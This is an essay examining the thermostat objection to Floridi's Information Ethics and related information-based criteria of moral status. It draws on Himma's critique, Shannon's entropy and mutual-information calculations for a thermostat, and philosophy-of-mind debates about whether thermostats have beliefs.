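# The thermostat objection to information-based criteria of moral status

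## Moral patients, information and how a thermostat works

Some philosophers hold that a thing matters morally for its own sake if it is an organised body of information whose states can get better or worse. The thermostat objection is that this view gives moral status to far too many things. A thermostat fits the description, yet hardly anyone believes that people owe a thermostat anything.

In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), Floridi defends the broadest view of this kind, that everything that exists has at least some minimal moral worth. A companion objection is that a test for improvement and deterioration may be too narrow, because it would miss a being that mattered morally even though nothing ever went better or worse for it. Both objections depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech, especially "harm", "interest" and "information".

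### Moral patients and direct duties

A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong. Philosophers use the term alongside "moral agent", which means a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. In *There’s something about Mary* (2004), a critique of Floridi, Himma says that X is a moral patient if and only if some moral agent has at least one duty about how to treat X and owes that duty to X.

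Himma uses a dog to show why the clause about owing matters. Suppose that dogs are not moral patients. A stranger still has a duty not to kick Himma's dog, but the stranger owes it to Himma, who would suffer if the dog suffered. Himma calls this an indirect duty because it concerns the dog but the stranger owes it to somebody else. An agent owes a direct duty to the being it concerns. A moral patient is the beneficiary of at least one direct duty.

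Moral status is the property of being a moral patient. Himma calls it "moral standing", and utilitarians tend to prefer "moral considerability". To have moral status, according to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count morally for one's own sake, at least a little.

People already have many indirect duties regarding thermostats. A tenant who smashes the landlord's thermostat wrongs the landlord, and a vandal who breaks one in a hospital ward wrongs the patients. Neither duty gives the device moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with Kant, who thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat other people. If that were the only reason, the duty would be for the sake of humans and would give animals no moral status.

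To find a direct duty, one has to set aside everyone else's stake and see whether any wrong remains. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, describes such a case. Someone beats to death a bird that has no owner and has attacked nobody, and no other person will ever find out. The act still seems wrong, and only the harm to the bird is left to explain why. The matching case for a thermostat would be a passer-by crushing one that has been discarded on an empty site and that nobody will ever use again.

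Himma distinguishes full moral status, which brings a whole array of rights such as the right to life, from a much weaker kind. A being with only the weaker kind has a right to have moral agents consider its well-being when they deliberate. Himma thinks even this weaker status must forbid something, because if every reason for destroying a thing were acceptable, its status would in practice amount to none. So the weaker status probably rules out, at the least, destroying the thing for no reason. A stone, on the usual view, lacks even that protection. If the thermostat has the weaker status, then the passer-by who crushed it for no reason wronged it.

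Himma points out that the phrase "intrinsic value", which appears in Floridi's title, has two uses. It can describe things that people value as ends in themselves, such as happiness, which is Mill's example. Philosophers also use it for things that deserve moral respect, meaning moral patients. Something can have intrinsic value in the first sense but not the second. People pursue pleasure for its own sake, but nobody owes pleasure anything, even though one can owe it to a person to respect her pleasure. So someone could show that a well-ordered state of a machine is a good thing to have in the world without showing that anyone owes the machine anything.

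### Interests, and two readings of one phrase

According to *Moral Status*, paintings and cars lack moral status because, unlike people, they have no interests. An interest is something that "can be promoted or set back", and when it is, things go well or badly for the individual who has it. Someone who wrecks a working car for fun may wrong its owner, whose interests suffer, but does not wrong the car. The same idea explains a familiar disagreement about plants, since people who think that a tree has moral status generally also think that it has interests.

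The chapter then makes interests part of its analysis of moral status. X has moral status if and only if X has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat X, and those obligations rest on X's interests. Himma's two-part definition is more neutral, since it requires a duty that the agent owes to X but does not specify what the duty rests on. The difference matters for the companion objection because the chapter's analysis rules out a moral patient without interests from the start, while Himma's leaves the possibility open. Some would accept such patients, construing moral status widely enough to cover shrines and idols. The chapter is sceptical of this usage, on the ground that a shrine gives others reasons only through the people who hold it sacred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that acting for an entity's sake might mean respecting its autonomy, which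 need not be the same as promoting its well-being.

Suppose, as a sample criterion, that a thing is a moral patient if it has informational states that "can be advanced or set back". The quoted phrase sounds like the definition of an interest, and it can be read in two ways.

On the broad reading, the phrase means only that the thing can be improved or damaged. Rust sets back a car and a slash sets back a painting, because each makes the object worse. On the narrow reading, the thing must have interests, so that events can be good or bad for it. Rust is bad for the car's owner but not for the car, so the car doesn't qualify.

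Such a criterion is appealing largely because of the narrow reading, since it is hard to explain why a being's interests should count for nothing, but it applies so widely largely because of the broad one. An argument that relies on interests to support its conclusion and then applies that conclusion to anything breakable switches between the two readings, and it needs a further premise to connect them.

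### What it takes to count too much

The sample criterion offers a sufficient condition, which means that whatever meets it is a moral patient. If a condition is necessary, whatever fails it is not a moral patient. Different counterexamples refute the two kinds of condition, and *Moral Status* gives one of each. The chapter takes it as an axiom that being a person, in the sense of understanding oneself as living through a life story, is enough for moral status. Being a person is not necessary, because newborn babies and the beaten bird have moral status and are not persons in that sense. Being biologically human is not necessary either, given the bird, and the chapter denies that it is sufficient, because a human corpse would then have moral status.

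The corpse illustrates overgeneration, the fault of a criterion that counts things which plainly should not count. The thermostat is used to make the same charge against information-based criteria, which make moral status depend on a thing's informational organisation. The charge applies only to claims that this organisation is sufficient for moral status. A philosopher who holds that it is necessary, but that something else is also needed, can accept that thermostats have it without giving up that view. The companion objection applies only to claims of necessity. The overgeneration charge also relies on the judgement that thermostats plainly lack moral status, which a determined opponent may reject.

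### Packages, bits and control signals

"Information" has at least three meanings in this debate, and whether an argument works can depend on which one its author means.

Floridi calls a package of data and rules of behaviour an information object. He takes the notion from object-oriented programming, a way of writing software in which the programmer bundles data with the operations that act on them. His example is a pawn in chess. The pawn's data include its colour and position. Its behaviour follows a few rules: it moves forward one square at a time, with the option of two on its first move; it captures diagonally; and on reaching the far side of the board it can become any piece except a king. The wooden piece is a placeholder, and a player who has lost it can use a cork instead without affecting the game.

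Almost anything becomes an information object under a suitable description. Floridi calls the set of features one chooses to observe a "level of abstraction". If we observe many features of a woman named Mary, she is a particular woman. If we observe fewer, she is a human being, then an animal, then a physical body. At the informational level she is a package of data and behaviours, and shares some properties with her digital customer profile, though Floridi adds that she need not be only that package. A thermostat can easily be described in the same way. Its data are its setting, its latest reading and the position of its switch, and its behaviour is the rule for when the switch closes. Turning the dial sends it what Floridi would call a message, an input from outside that triggers one of the object's operations.

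None of this involves measurement. Floridi warns that his concept "should not be confused" with the quantitative concepts of information theory.

Those concepts go back to the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry, and for that purpose he set aside what messages mean. What matters is that the actual message is one out of a set of possible messages. The more possibilities there are, and the more evenly the probabilities spread over them, the greater the uncertainty that a message removes. Shannon's measure of that uncertainty is the entropy,

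H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities give exactly 1 bit. A certainty gives 0. Shannon remarks that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit, and the switch in a simple thermostat is a device of that kind.

He also needed a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, because noise on a line can turn a 0 into a 1. Call the transmitted signal x and the received signal y. Before anything arrives, the uncertainty about x is H(x). Some uncertainty remains once y is known, and Shannon writes this remainder as H_y(x). The difference,

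R = H(x) − H_y(x),

is the information that gets through. Shannon observes that it is also, in a sense, the number of bits common to the two variables. The modern name is mutual information. It measures correlation, and one can calculate it for any pair of variables, whether or not anybody is sending a message.

Engineers who build regulators use "information" in another sense, to mean a signal that a device uses to correct an error. According to the engineering association IEEE, a controller monitors a system's output, compares it with a desired value and adjusts the input to reduce the difference. Asaro calls this negative feedback in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, a history of the science of control and communication. In his account, a mechanism receives information about the result of its own action, calculates a correction from its distance to a goal that somebody has specified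 beforehand, and acts to reduce that distance. He gives the thermostat as an example of how simple such a mechanism can be.

Strictly speaking, a criterion is information-theoretic only if it is built on Shannon's quantities. Some stricter proposals start with Shannon's measures and add conditions on how a system uses the correlations. Floridi's criterion is not information-theoretic in this sense, and neither is a rule that counts everything with a feedback loop as a moral patient. "Information-based" covers all of these criteria.

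### The thermostat, step by step

A basic heating thermostat works as follows.

1. A sensor responds to the temperature of the air. In many older wall models it is a coil of two metals bonded together, which bends as it warms because the two expand at different rates.
2. Someone adjusts the device to a temperature, say 20 °C. This is the set point.
3. The device compares the sensor's state with the set point. In the coil model the comparison involves no arithmetic: turning the dial changes how far the coil must bend before it opens an electrical contact.
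4. If the room is colder than the set point, a switch closes. If the room is warm enough, the switch opens.
5. The closed switch turns on the heater. The air warms, the sensor responds to the warmer air, and the cycle starts again.

Psych Web's *negative feedback* describes the same sequence for a house kept at 75 degrees Fahrenheit, where a signal goes to a relay and the system stops once the room reaches the setting. Real thermostats usually switch on and off at slightly different temperatures to keep the heater from cycling rapidly, but this doesn't affect the argument.

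Shannon's measure can quantify how well the switch tracks the room. Suppose the room is either too cold or warm enough, with equal probability whenever someone checks. The uncertainty about the room is then 1 bit. If the switch always matches the room's condition, seeing the switch removes all of that uncertainty, so the switch and the room share 1 − 0 = 1 bit of mutual information.

Let the sensor age until the switch is wrong 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. A person who sees the switch closed now gives a probability of 0.9 to a cold room and 0.1 to a warm one. The remaining uncertainty is

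−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits,

which leaves about 0.531 bits in common. A tenth of the readings are wrong and nearly half of the shared information has gone. That seems too harsh a penalty until one recalls a point that Shannon makes about noisy lines, that the receiver does not know where the errors are. He works the case of one error in a hundred and gets 0.919 bits per symbol, when a first guess would have been 0.99. At the extreme, where the received signal has nothing to do with the transmitted one, half the symbols still come out right by luck and the line carries nothing. Cutting the thermostat's sensor has that effect. Whether the switch then sticks in one position or flips at random, it shares 0 bits with the room.

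| How often the switch is wrong | Uncertainty left about the room (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1% of the time | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 1 |

The last row is correct. If an electrician wires the switch backwards, so that it heats a warm room but not a cold one, anyone who knows about the wiring can still tell with certainty from the switch whether the room is warm or cold. Mutual information measures how tightly two things vary together, so it is the same whether the switch is wired correctly or backwards. The engineers' notion of a control signal does distinguish the two cases, because it requires the signal to reduce the error.

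The mutual information between the thermostat and the room also depends on the weather. In a mild month when the room is too cold only one time in ten, the uncertainty about the room is 0.469 bits, so the mutual information cannot exceed that, even if the thermostat is flawless. If the room is never cold, the mutual information is zero even though the thermostat still works. So a drop in mutual information does not by itself show that someone has damaged the device. One has to hold the room's behaviour fixed and see how a change in the device affects the mutual information.

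The remaining uncertainty also measures how much information is needed to correct the errors. In one of Shannon's theorems, an observer sees both the original signal and the faulty copy, and sends corrections down a second line. Errors can become as rare as one likes if that line carries as many bits as the remaining uncertainty, but not if it carries fewer. For the thermostat that errs one time in ten, the corrections would need about 0.469 bits per reading. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, a paper on regulation in living things and machines, relates this theorem to a general law about regulators, so the engineers' sense of information and Shannon's are connected but not the same.

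On the broad reading, a thermostat has informational states that can be advanced or set back. Even if the room behaves as before, dirt on the contacts can reduce the thermostat's information from 1 bit to 0.53, someone with pliers can reduce it to 0, and a technician can restore it to 1 by cleaning or reconnecting the parts. The other two senses of information give the same answer, since a broken sensor spoils the data and behaviour in Floridi's package and stops the controller from correcting its error. The narrow reading also requires that the fall from 1 to 0 be bad for the thermostat, as well as for the people who are now cold, and the table contains no evidence on whether it is.

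## The view that whatever can be damaged deserves some respect

Floridi thinks a thing can deserve moral respect without having any interests. If he is right, damage to a thermostat's sensor matters morally to some degree, whether or not it is bad for the thermostat. He calls this theory Information Ethics, and in *Information ethics* (1999) he offered it as a foundation for computer ethics, which had mostly borrowed its principles from general theories about human conduct.

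Floridi says that most ethical theories start from the agent or the action. Their defenders ask whether a person has a good character, or whether what she did follows the right rule or has good results. Environmental ethicists start instead from whatever the action affects, and Floridi extends their approach to treat every entity as a possible moral patient. He counts any consistent packet of information as an entity, including paintings, stars and stones, as well as ancestors and future generations. Each has an initial right, which other considerations can override, "to exist and develop in a way which is appropriate to its nature".

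The view that whatever can be damaged deserves some respect sounds extravagant. Its support comes from cases in which people feel that someone has done wrong but the usual theories can't easily explain why.

### A boy at a dump

Floridi describes a boy playing at a dump full of abandoned cars. Nobody else ever goes there, and nobody will ever want anything in it. The boy has a wonderful time throwing stones through the windscreens. Floridi expects most people to disapprove, if only mildly, and to call it vandalism. The case closely resembles that of the passer-by who crushes a discarded thermostat on an empty site, so anyone who disapproves of what the boy does has some reason to take the thermostat seriously.

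Floridi considers whether other ethical theories can explain what is wrong with the boy's game. A life-centred ethics gives no ground for objection, since nothing living is harmed. A utilitarian should if anything approve, because the boy is happier and nobody is worse off. A Kantian may ask whether the boy could will that everyone act as he does, and he could. Virtue ethics comes closest, because a virtue ethicist can say that the game is bad for the boy's character. Floridi answers that people predict this effect only because they already think the game is wrong. He concludes that the game is wrong because the boy is destroying the objects pointlessly, with no care for what they are.

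The answer to virtue ethics is too quick. One can criticise the boy for the pleasure he takes now in wrecking things, without predicting what kind of man he will become. In another of Floridi's cases, Achilles drags Hector's corpse behind his chariot, and Floridi concedes that a supporter of virtue ethics can easily find fault with Achilles's attitude. If the boy's fault also lies in his attitude, the windscreens need not have any moral status. It is also hard to judge the boy without remembering that windscreens usually have owners and that broken glass can cut people.

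Floridi also imagines that engineers have produced cows with no sensation, and that people carve meat from them while they are still alive. He thinks that most people would find this repugnant, and he explains the reaction by the integrity of the cow's body. But the cow is alive, so someone who thinks that all living things deserve respect can explain the reaction just as well. The example counts against limiting respect to sentient beings, but it doesn't show that nonliving things deserve respect too.

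### What Mary still has

The fullest argument is in the 2002 paper, where Floridi starts with a human being and takes away one property after another. Kant held that only free and rational beings have dignity, a worth with no price or equivalent. Suppose Mary is brain-dead from birth and so will never act freely or on purpose. Most people believe she still deserves some respect. Floridi considers four things a follower of Kant might say about her.

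- She deserves no respect. This is consistent, but it means that anyone could dispose of her organs without raising a moral question.
- It is logically possible for her to be free. It is also logically possible for a chicken to be free.
- Human beings are free by nature, so Mary has the potential for freedom even though her condition prevents her from realising it. Floridi replies that people can lose a potential. A healthy man could become a marathon runner, but not if he loses his legs, and Mary's loss is just as permanent.
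- In normal circumstances Mary would have been free. Floridi grants that nobody could say this of a chicken. But it follows only that she would have deserved respect, when the question is whether she deserves it as she is.

Each of these answers turns on freedom, which Mary does not have. Floridi suggests looking at what she does have, and he borrows the idea of inheritance from object-oriented programming. An opponent can capture any chess piece except the king. A programmer who has written this rule for pieces in general need not write it again for pawns, because the pawn inherits it. Promotion at the far side of the board, on the other hand, is local to pawns. In the same way, freedom is local to persons, while being a living organism is something that persons inherit from a wider class. Take away Mary's freedom and she keeps the inherited attribute, so one can still respect her as a living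 organism. (Floridi adds "capable of feelings", which can hardly be true of someone brain-dead from birth, but the argument survives without the phrase.)

Floridi then repeats the step. If Mary is dead, she is no longer a living organism, yet her corpse still seems to deserve some respect, as Hector's did, so something more general than life must explain that respect. Each step raises the level of abstraction, until Mary is treated simply as an information object, like the pawn. He concludes that being an information object is the least a thing needs to have intrinsic value. Since everything that exists is an information object, everything that exists has some intrinsic value.

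The argument assumes that respect for a corpse must rest on a property that the corpse has now and shares with a wider class of things. But that respect could rest on the corpse's history, or on its relation to other people.

### Himma's replies

Himma concludes that Floridi's arguments do not support the theory and that the theory conflicts with ordinary moral intuitions. He reconstructs the argument about Mary in five steps.

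1. Mary has moral status and deserves respect.
2. If moral status came only from the sources that Kantian, animal-centred, life-centred and land-centred theories recognise, Mary would have none.
3. So there must be some other source.
4. The only other possible explanation is that Mary deserves respect as an information object.
5. So Mary deserves respect as an information object.

Himma thinks Kantians may be able to explain why Mary's body deserves respect. Many people who think that only persons have full moral status also think that a dead person's body deserves respect because of who she was, and they respect her will for the same reason. If Mary developed the brain structures for rational agency before she was born, then she was once a person on this view, and her body has the same claim to respect as any other dead person's. Floridi could stipulate that she never developed them. Himma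 also suggests that Kantians could extend some status to potential persons, but this might then fail too, since he accepts that a fetus whose genes rule out the necessary development may not be a potential person. He points out, however, that many people have no clear intuition about such cases, so the stipulations that rule out a Kantian explanation also make people less sure that there is anything to explain.

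Floridi does not rule out other explanations. Some religious believers hold that Mary's soul survives and that mistreating her body harms it, and others that her body deserves respect as the creation of a perfect God. One might also say that existing in the physical world is enough to deserve respect. Himma doesn't find this last view especially intuitive, but he finds it easier to believe than the view that a thing deserves respect because a set of propositions describes it.

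A stronger objection compares Mary with a rock. Considered only as information objects, the two are alike, so the theory cannot explain why Mary deserves more respect than a rock, or why people treat a stillborn child with more reverence than a miscarried fetus. Floridi can reply, as he believes, that life, sentience and rationality add to a thing's worth, but his critics can say the same without appealing to information objects. He might also reply that he meant only to identify the lowest level of worth. The example would then support him much less than it seemed to, because people bury the dead and feel differently about Mary's body than about gravel.

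One can also give up the belief that Mary has moral status. Himma reports that when his students think death ends a person's existence completely, they often decide on reflection that nobody owes the dead anything. They explain the usual practices by indirect duties to friends and family, or by good consequences. For example, people work harder to save for their loved ones if they trust others to carry out their wishes. Himma believes that corpses deserve respect, but he would give up that belief if keeping it required him to accept duties to rocks, garbage and things that might have existed but never did. So even if Floridi were right that no other theory explains Mary's moral status, a reader could accept both her status and his theory or reject both, and the argument gives no reason to prefer accepting them.

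### The revision of Taylor's argument

Floridi has another argument, which does not depend on Mary. He adapts it from Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher who defended respect for all living things. In Floridi's outline, Taylor holds that an entity has intrinsic value if and only if it has a good of its own, meaning that it can benefit or be harmed, and its flourishing is a good thing. Plants and animals meet these conditions and non-living things do not, so Floridi has to explain how an information object could have a good of its own.

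Floridi first argues that Taylor's conditions cover more than a defender of living things would want, because a company, a political party or a government can meet them, and perhaps a software agent that pursues goals can too. Himma answers that the good of a company is really the good of its shareholders, which is plausible but doesn't address the software agent. Floridi also thinks the conditions exclude too much. He argues that if God exists, God deserves respect, even though nothing can benefit or harm God. He makes a similar but weaker case for the two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan.

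Floridi's remedy is to treat benefit and harm as one kind of a more general pair, enhancement and damage. He looks at the properties a thing has, even if it does nothing, rather than at what it strives to become, as Taylor does. A thing has a good of its own, in this new sense, if those properties can get better or worse.

1. An entity x is subject to moral respect if and only if x has intrinsic value.
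2. x has intrinsic value if and only if
   (a) x has a good of its own, meaning that something can enhance or damage x; and
   (b) x's existence as x is a good thing.
3. All existing entities, including information objects, satisfy both (a) and (b).
4. So all existing entities have some intrinsic value and are subject to some moral respect.

A thermostat satisfies (a), since dirt can degrade it and a technician can restore it. This is the broad reading of "can be advanced or set back", and Floridi adopts it openly. But he gives little reason to think that damage matters morally in the way harm does, and Himma is right to complain that he insinuates this without arguing for it. Theft is a kind of taking, but the reason theft is wrong does not apply to all taking. Similarly, if harm matters because it is bad for someone, that reason may not apply to all damage.

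Being damageable meets only one of Floridi's two conditions, though. Condition (b) requires that the thermostat's existence as a thermostat be good apart from any use. Its usefulness to the people whose room it heats doesn't count, because Floridi has set instrumental value aside. A critic who says that Floridi makes things moral patients merely because they can break has left out (b).

Himma says that the claim that everything satisfies both conditions "receives no intuitive defense whatsoever", and he asks in particular for a reason to believe (b). Brey, in *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?* (2008), also finds no convincing argument in Floridi for the minimal worth of everything that exists. Floridi does offer some support for (b) in the 1999 paper, where he points out that every ethical theory starts from a first principle, such as happiness, duty or life, and that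 people can dispute those too. That is true, but the goodness of existence is an equally good starting point only if it is about as believable as the others. Himma observes that defenders of animals start from the belief that cruelty is wrong, which nearly everyone accepts, and need little further argument. There is no similarly accepted starting point for arguing that every existing object is good.

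A thought experiment in the 2002 paper is more convincing. Floridi imagines two worlds that are alike except that a unique database no longer exists in one of them. He thinks the world with the database is better, perhaps very slightly, because there is more in it. Many readers may agree, but some will be thinking of people who might one day consult the database. Without any such people, the intuition is much weaker. Even if it remains, it is a judgement about which world is better. Pleasure also makes a world better without being a moral patient, so (b) could be true in the sense the example supports even if the database is not a moral patient.

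The database's uniqueness also matters. Floridi says it would be silly to call the destruction of an old copy a moral crime in itself. Yet the copy exists and can be damaged, so it ought to satisfy (a) and (b) as well as the original does. If losing it matters less because another copy remains, then the value seems to lie in how much information the world contains. A single object would then matter only for what it adds to that total, and a mass-produced thermostat would add almost nothing.

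Floridi does not use (b) to exclude anything. He thinks that only a logical contradiction is worthless and that no object is positively bad. Evil belongs to actions, which he calls negative messages when they damage what they affect. Everything that exists therefore passes, and a reader who doubts that all existing things have value will doubt (b) for the same reason. Capurro's *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* criticises the underlying idea that value is a first-order category of being.

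Floridi's revised argument also conflicts with his explanation of it. He says that having a good of its own should imply having intrinsic value but not the other way round, and "certainly not 'if and only if'", yet he writes "if and only if" into the argument. This creates a problem for his claim that the new argument covers God. If nothing can benefit or harm a perfect being, it is hard to see what could enhance or damage one, and on the two-way version a God who fails (a) has no intrinsic value. The one-way version would let him say that (a) and (b) are enough for intrinsic value while allowing that something could have it on other grounds. He would lose nothing by this, since he isn't trying to rule anything out.

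### Entropy and the four laws

To say what respect for information objects would require, Floridi gives four laws about the infosphere, his name for the whole environment of information objects and their relations. In Floridi's 1999 numbering, put as instructions, they are:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the welfare of information by extending, improving and enriching the infosphere.

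By these laws, the passer-by should not crush the thermostat, and repairing it would be a small good deed. Breaking a lower-numbered law is more blameworthy. An action is commendable without qualification only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other laws. Floridi accepts that most good actions cause some entropy, and he counts them as good on balance because they leave the infosphere better than it was. But in the same paper he says that an increase in entropy is never morally justified, even when it is inevitable. A builder who knocks down a ruined wall to make room for a house therefore seems to have done something that is good on balance but cannot be morally justified.

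Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the loss of form, pattern, differentiation or content, and in 2002 he describes it as the "destruction, pollution and depletion" of information objects. This differs from both Shannon's entropy and entropy in physics. Physical entropy is a measure of disorder at the level of atoms and molecules, and it rises when an ice cube melts in a glass of water, although nobody has wronged the ice. The total for a system and its surroundings never falls, so a duty to prevent physical entropy from increasing would be hopeless, and Floridi says explicitly that he isn't asking people to fight thermodynamics.

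Shannon's entropy differs from Floridi's in another way, as the thermostat shows. Suppose again that the room is too cold half the time. A perfect switch is closed half the time, and the entropy of its position is 1 bit. If someone cuts the sensor so that the switch flips at random, the entropy is still 1 bit. If the switch sticks, the entropy falls to 0. Both faults ruin the thermostat, so both raise its entropy in Floridi's sense, but neither raises its entropy in Shannon's. Floridi defines entropy differently because he cares about content, and a string of nonsense can score as high on Shannon's measure as a sensible sentence.

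This leaves him without a unit. He writes of an action's information minus its entropy, as though one could subtract them, but he also doubts that quantities can play more than a conceptual role in solving moral problems. Instead of a measure, he offers a tentative list of 27 good features of the infosphere, including security, accuracy, integrity and accessibility. Most have a corresponding form of entropy. The list is sensible, but its items conflict. Disclosure is the entropy that corresponds to confidentiality, and secrecy is the entropy that corresponds to dissemination. A hospital that seals a patient's file therefore reduces one form of entropy and increases another, and the four laws provide no way to decide which matters more.

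Himma's more basic objection is that nobody can destroy an information object. He takes such an object to be a set of propositions that describe a thing, and a set of propositions is abstract, like a number. If someone smashes a disk, the propositions about the disk and its contents remain unchanged, so nobody can break a law against destroying information objects. The laws make sense as protection for disks, documents and other things people learn from, but justifying that protection requires only the claim that people value information.

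Floridi can escape the charge that his laws are unbreakable by saying that the information object is the thing itself under a certain description. *Ética de la información* (Floridi 2006) suggests this by comparing informational descriptions to chemical ones. A chemist can describe an agent as 70% water and 30% other things, and the informational description is another way of describing the same agent. On this reading, breaking the thermostat damages an information object. But everything has a chemical description too, and since nobody infers from this that everything deserves respect as a chemical object, having an informational description is no better a reason for respect.

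In *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?*, Floridi (1999) tries to explain how a person could come to feel the force of such a reason. An agent first recognises that she too is an information entity (ontic uniformity), then recognises the dignity of all the others (ontic solidarity). In his 2002 version, she extends to a database the respect that she would expect from others as an information object. It is not obvious that anyone expects such respect. People want others not to hurt them, deceive them or get in their way. The nearest thing to an example is Floridi's case of a husband who secretly reads his wife's diary and finds only memories of their love. He has wronged her even though the contents are harmless, and Floridi explains this by saying that a person is her information. But the person he has wronged is his wife, who has interests. Burning the diary at her request would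 not wrong the diary.

### The widening circle and the burden of proof

Floridi also appeals to history. Moral concern once covered only citizens and now extends, for many people, to the whole living world. Aldo Leopold, whose "land ethic" Floridi quotes, included soils and waters as well. Floridi thinks it is time to include information objects.

As Himma says, this is the wrong kind of argument. The fact that philosophers have widened the circle before is no reason to widen it again, and some of the earlier extensions may be mistakes. In 2004 Himma described even the claim that animals have moral status as a minority position, and he called the views that extend status to ecosystems and artworks fringe positions. At most the history is a reason for keeping an open mind. The defenders of each extension also had to justify it by pointing to a similarity, such as that animals suffer as people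 do, or that plants have a good of their own as animals do. An information object resembles a person in having a description, which is a much weaker similarity.

Floridi's argument about the burden of proof is better. He asks why someone who extends respect beyond human beings should think that life matters in itself but existence does not. He claims that anyone who excludes non-living things has chosen a level of abstraction arbitrarily, and that people already respect lifeless things for their own sake. He cites a geologists' code that forbids disfiguring rocks with painted numbers, and an Italian librarians' code that includes duties toward documents. Such codes are weak evidence, since they may protect the rocks for later visitors and the documents for readers. Floridi also quotes the philosopher Arne Naess, who wrote that all things in the biosphere have an equal right "to live and blossom",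 but a thermostat can't do either.

Still, it is reasonable to ask critics for a reason, and Floridi claims only to shift part of the burden of proof. Critics usually have a reason. Himma quotes Peter Singer, the utilitarian defender of animals, who says that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it cannot suffer and so has none. A mouse can suffer, and therefore has an interest in not being kicked. Singer may have drawn the line in the wrong place, as a defender of plants will say, but he did not draw it arbitrarily, because the capacity to suffer explains why kicking the mouse matters and kicking the stone does not. Floridi's highest level of abstraction leaves out this difference, along with everything else that distinguishes a mouse from a stone, so someone who considers them only at that level can find no good reason to treat them differently.

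## The objection that thermostats, rocks and rubbish would count

Many people find it unbelievable that everything deserves some respect. A critic can turn that reaction into the following argument, which uses a thermostat as its example.

1. Anything whose informational states can be advanced or set back is a moral patient.
2. A thermostat has informational states that can be advanced or set back.
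3. So if (1) is true, a thermostat is a moral patient, and someone owes it at least one duty.
4. Nobody owes a thermostat anything.
5. So (1) is false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of (1) has to deny either (2) or (4). Floridi denies (4) because he thinks people owe every existing thing a little respect. (He also requires that the thing's existence be good, but he thinks everything meets that condition.) Someone who takes "advanced or set back" to apply only to things with interests denies (2). Other defenders revise (1) to require more elaborate organisation than a thermostat has. Philosophers who tie moral status to having a mind can accept the whole argument, since they don't believe (1).

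The phrase has to mean the same thing in (1) and (2). On the broad reading, (2) is hard to deny, since cutting the sensor plainly makes the device worse, and whether the argument succeeds depends on (4). On the narrow reading, a critic has to show that cutting the sensor is bad for the thermostat itself, which few critics want to do because they usually think a thermostat has no interests. So the argument works best against people like Floridi, who deliberately adopt the broad reading.

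The term "thermostat objection" covers a family of counterexamples, since other objects can take the thermostat's place. Himma uses rocks, boxes, nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage, and Brey uses lint, human excrement and vats of toxic waste. Neither mentions a thermostat, an example philosophers know mainly from a dispute about the mind.

### The thermostat as an example in the philosophy of mind

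John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. It has no beliefs about other things, such as the weather or its own beliefs. McCarthy granted that an engineer can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he liked the example because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing a belief to a machine involves.

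In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He thought that the study of the mind has to start from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies thermostats have beliefs is false. The argument about moral status has the same form: a criterion that implies thermostats are moral patients is false.

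Daniel Dennett was closer to McCarthy. In *True Believers* (1981) he held, roughly, that a thing has beliefs if one can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there does not help anyone predict what the lectern will do. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but its states are barely about temperature, since the same mechanism with other parts attached could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers give it more ways to sense and act on the room, its states come to be about the room in particular. Dennett thought that real belief does not suddenly begin at any point in this process.

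In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers asked what it might be like to be a thermostat, while exploring the idea that experience accompanies information wherever it occurs. If that idea is right, a thermostat with three states has an extremely simple experience, with three possible values and nothing that deserves to be called thought. Chalmers did not claim to have proved this, but he thought anyone who calls it crazy should explain why.

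None of these arguments is about what people owe to thermostats. Someone could agree with McCarthy that a thermostat has beliefs and still see nothing wrong with scrapping it. But the dispute does affect how confidently a critic can assert (4), because able philosophers disagreed with Searle when he treated it as obvious that a thermostat has no mental life.

### What a thermostat adds to a rock

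A rock is as useful an example as a thermostat for objecting to Floridi's theory. It may even be a better one, because a rock has no designer, and an abandoned thermostat can still remind people of the person whose room it heated. People also say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, which may make them feel that it has a point of view.

The thermostat is a useful counterexample because it meets some criteria that a rock does not, and a counterexample can refute only a criterion that it meets. A rock lying in the sun warms up, so its temperature shares information with the weather in Shannon's sense. But nothing in the rock uses that information, whereas a thermostat uses its reading to correct the temperature.

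| Proposed sufficient condition for moral status | Rock | Thermostat | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being an information object | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Having states that share information with the surroundings | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Acting on information to correct errors | Fails it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Being able to suffer | Fails it | Fails it, on the usual view | Meets it |

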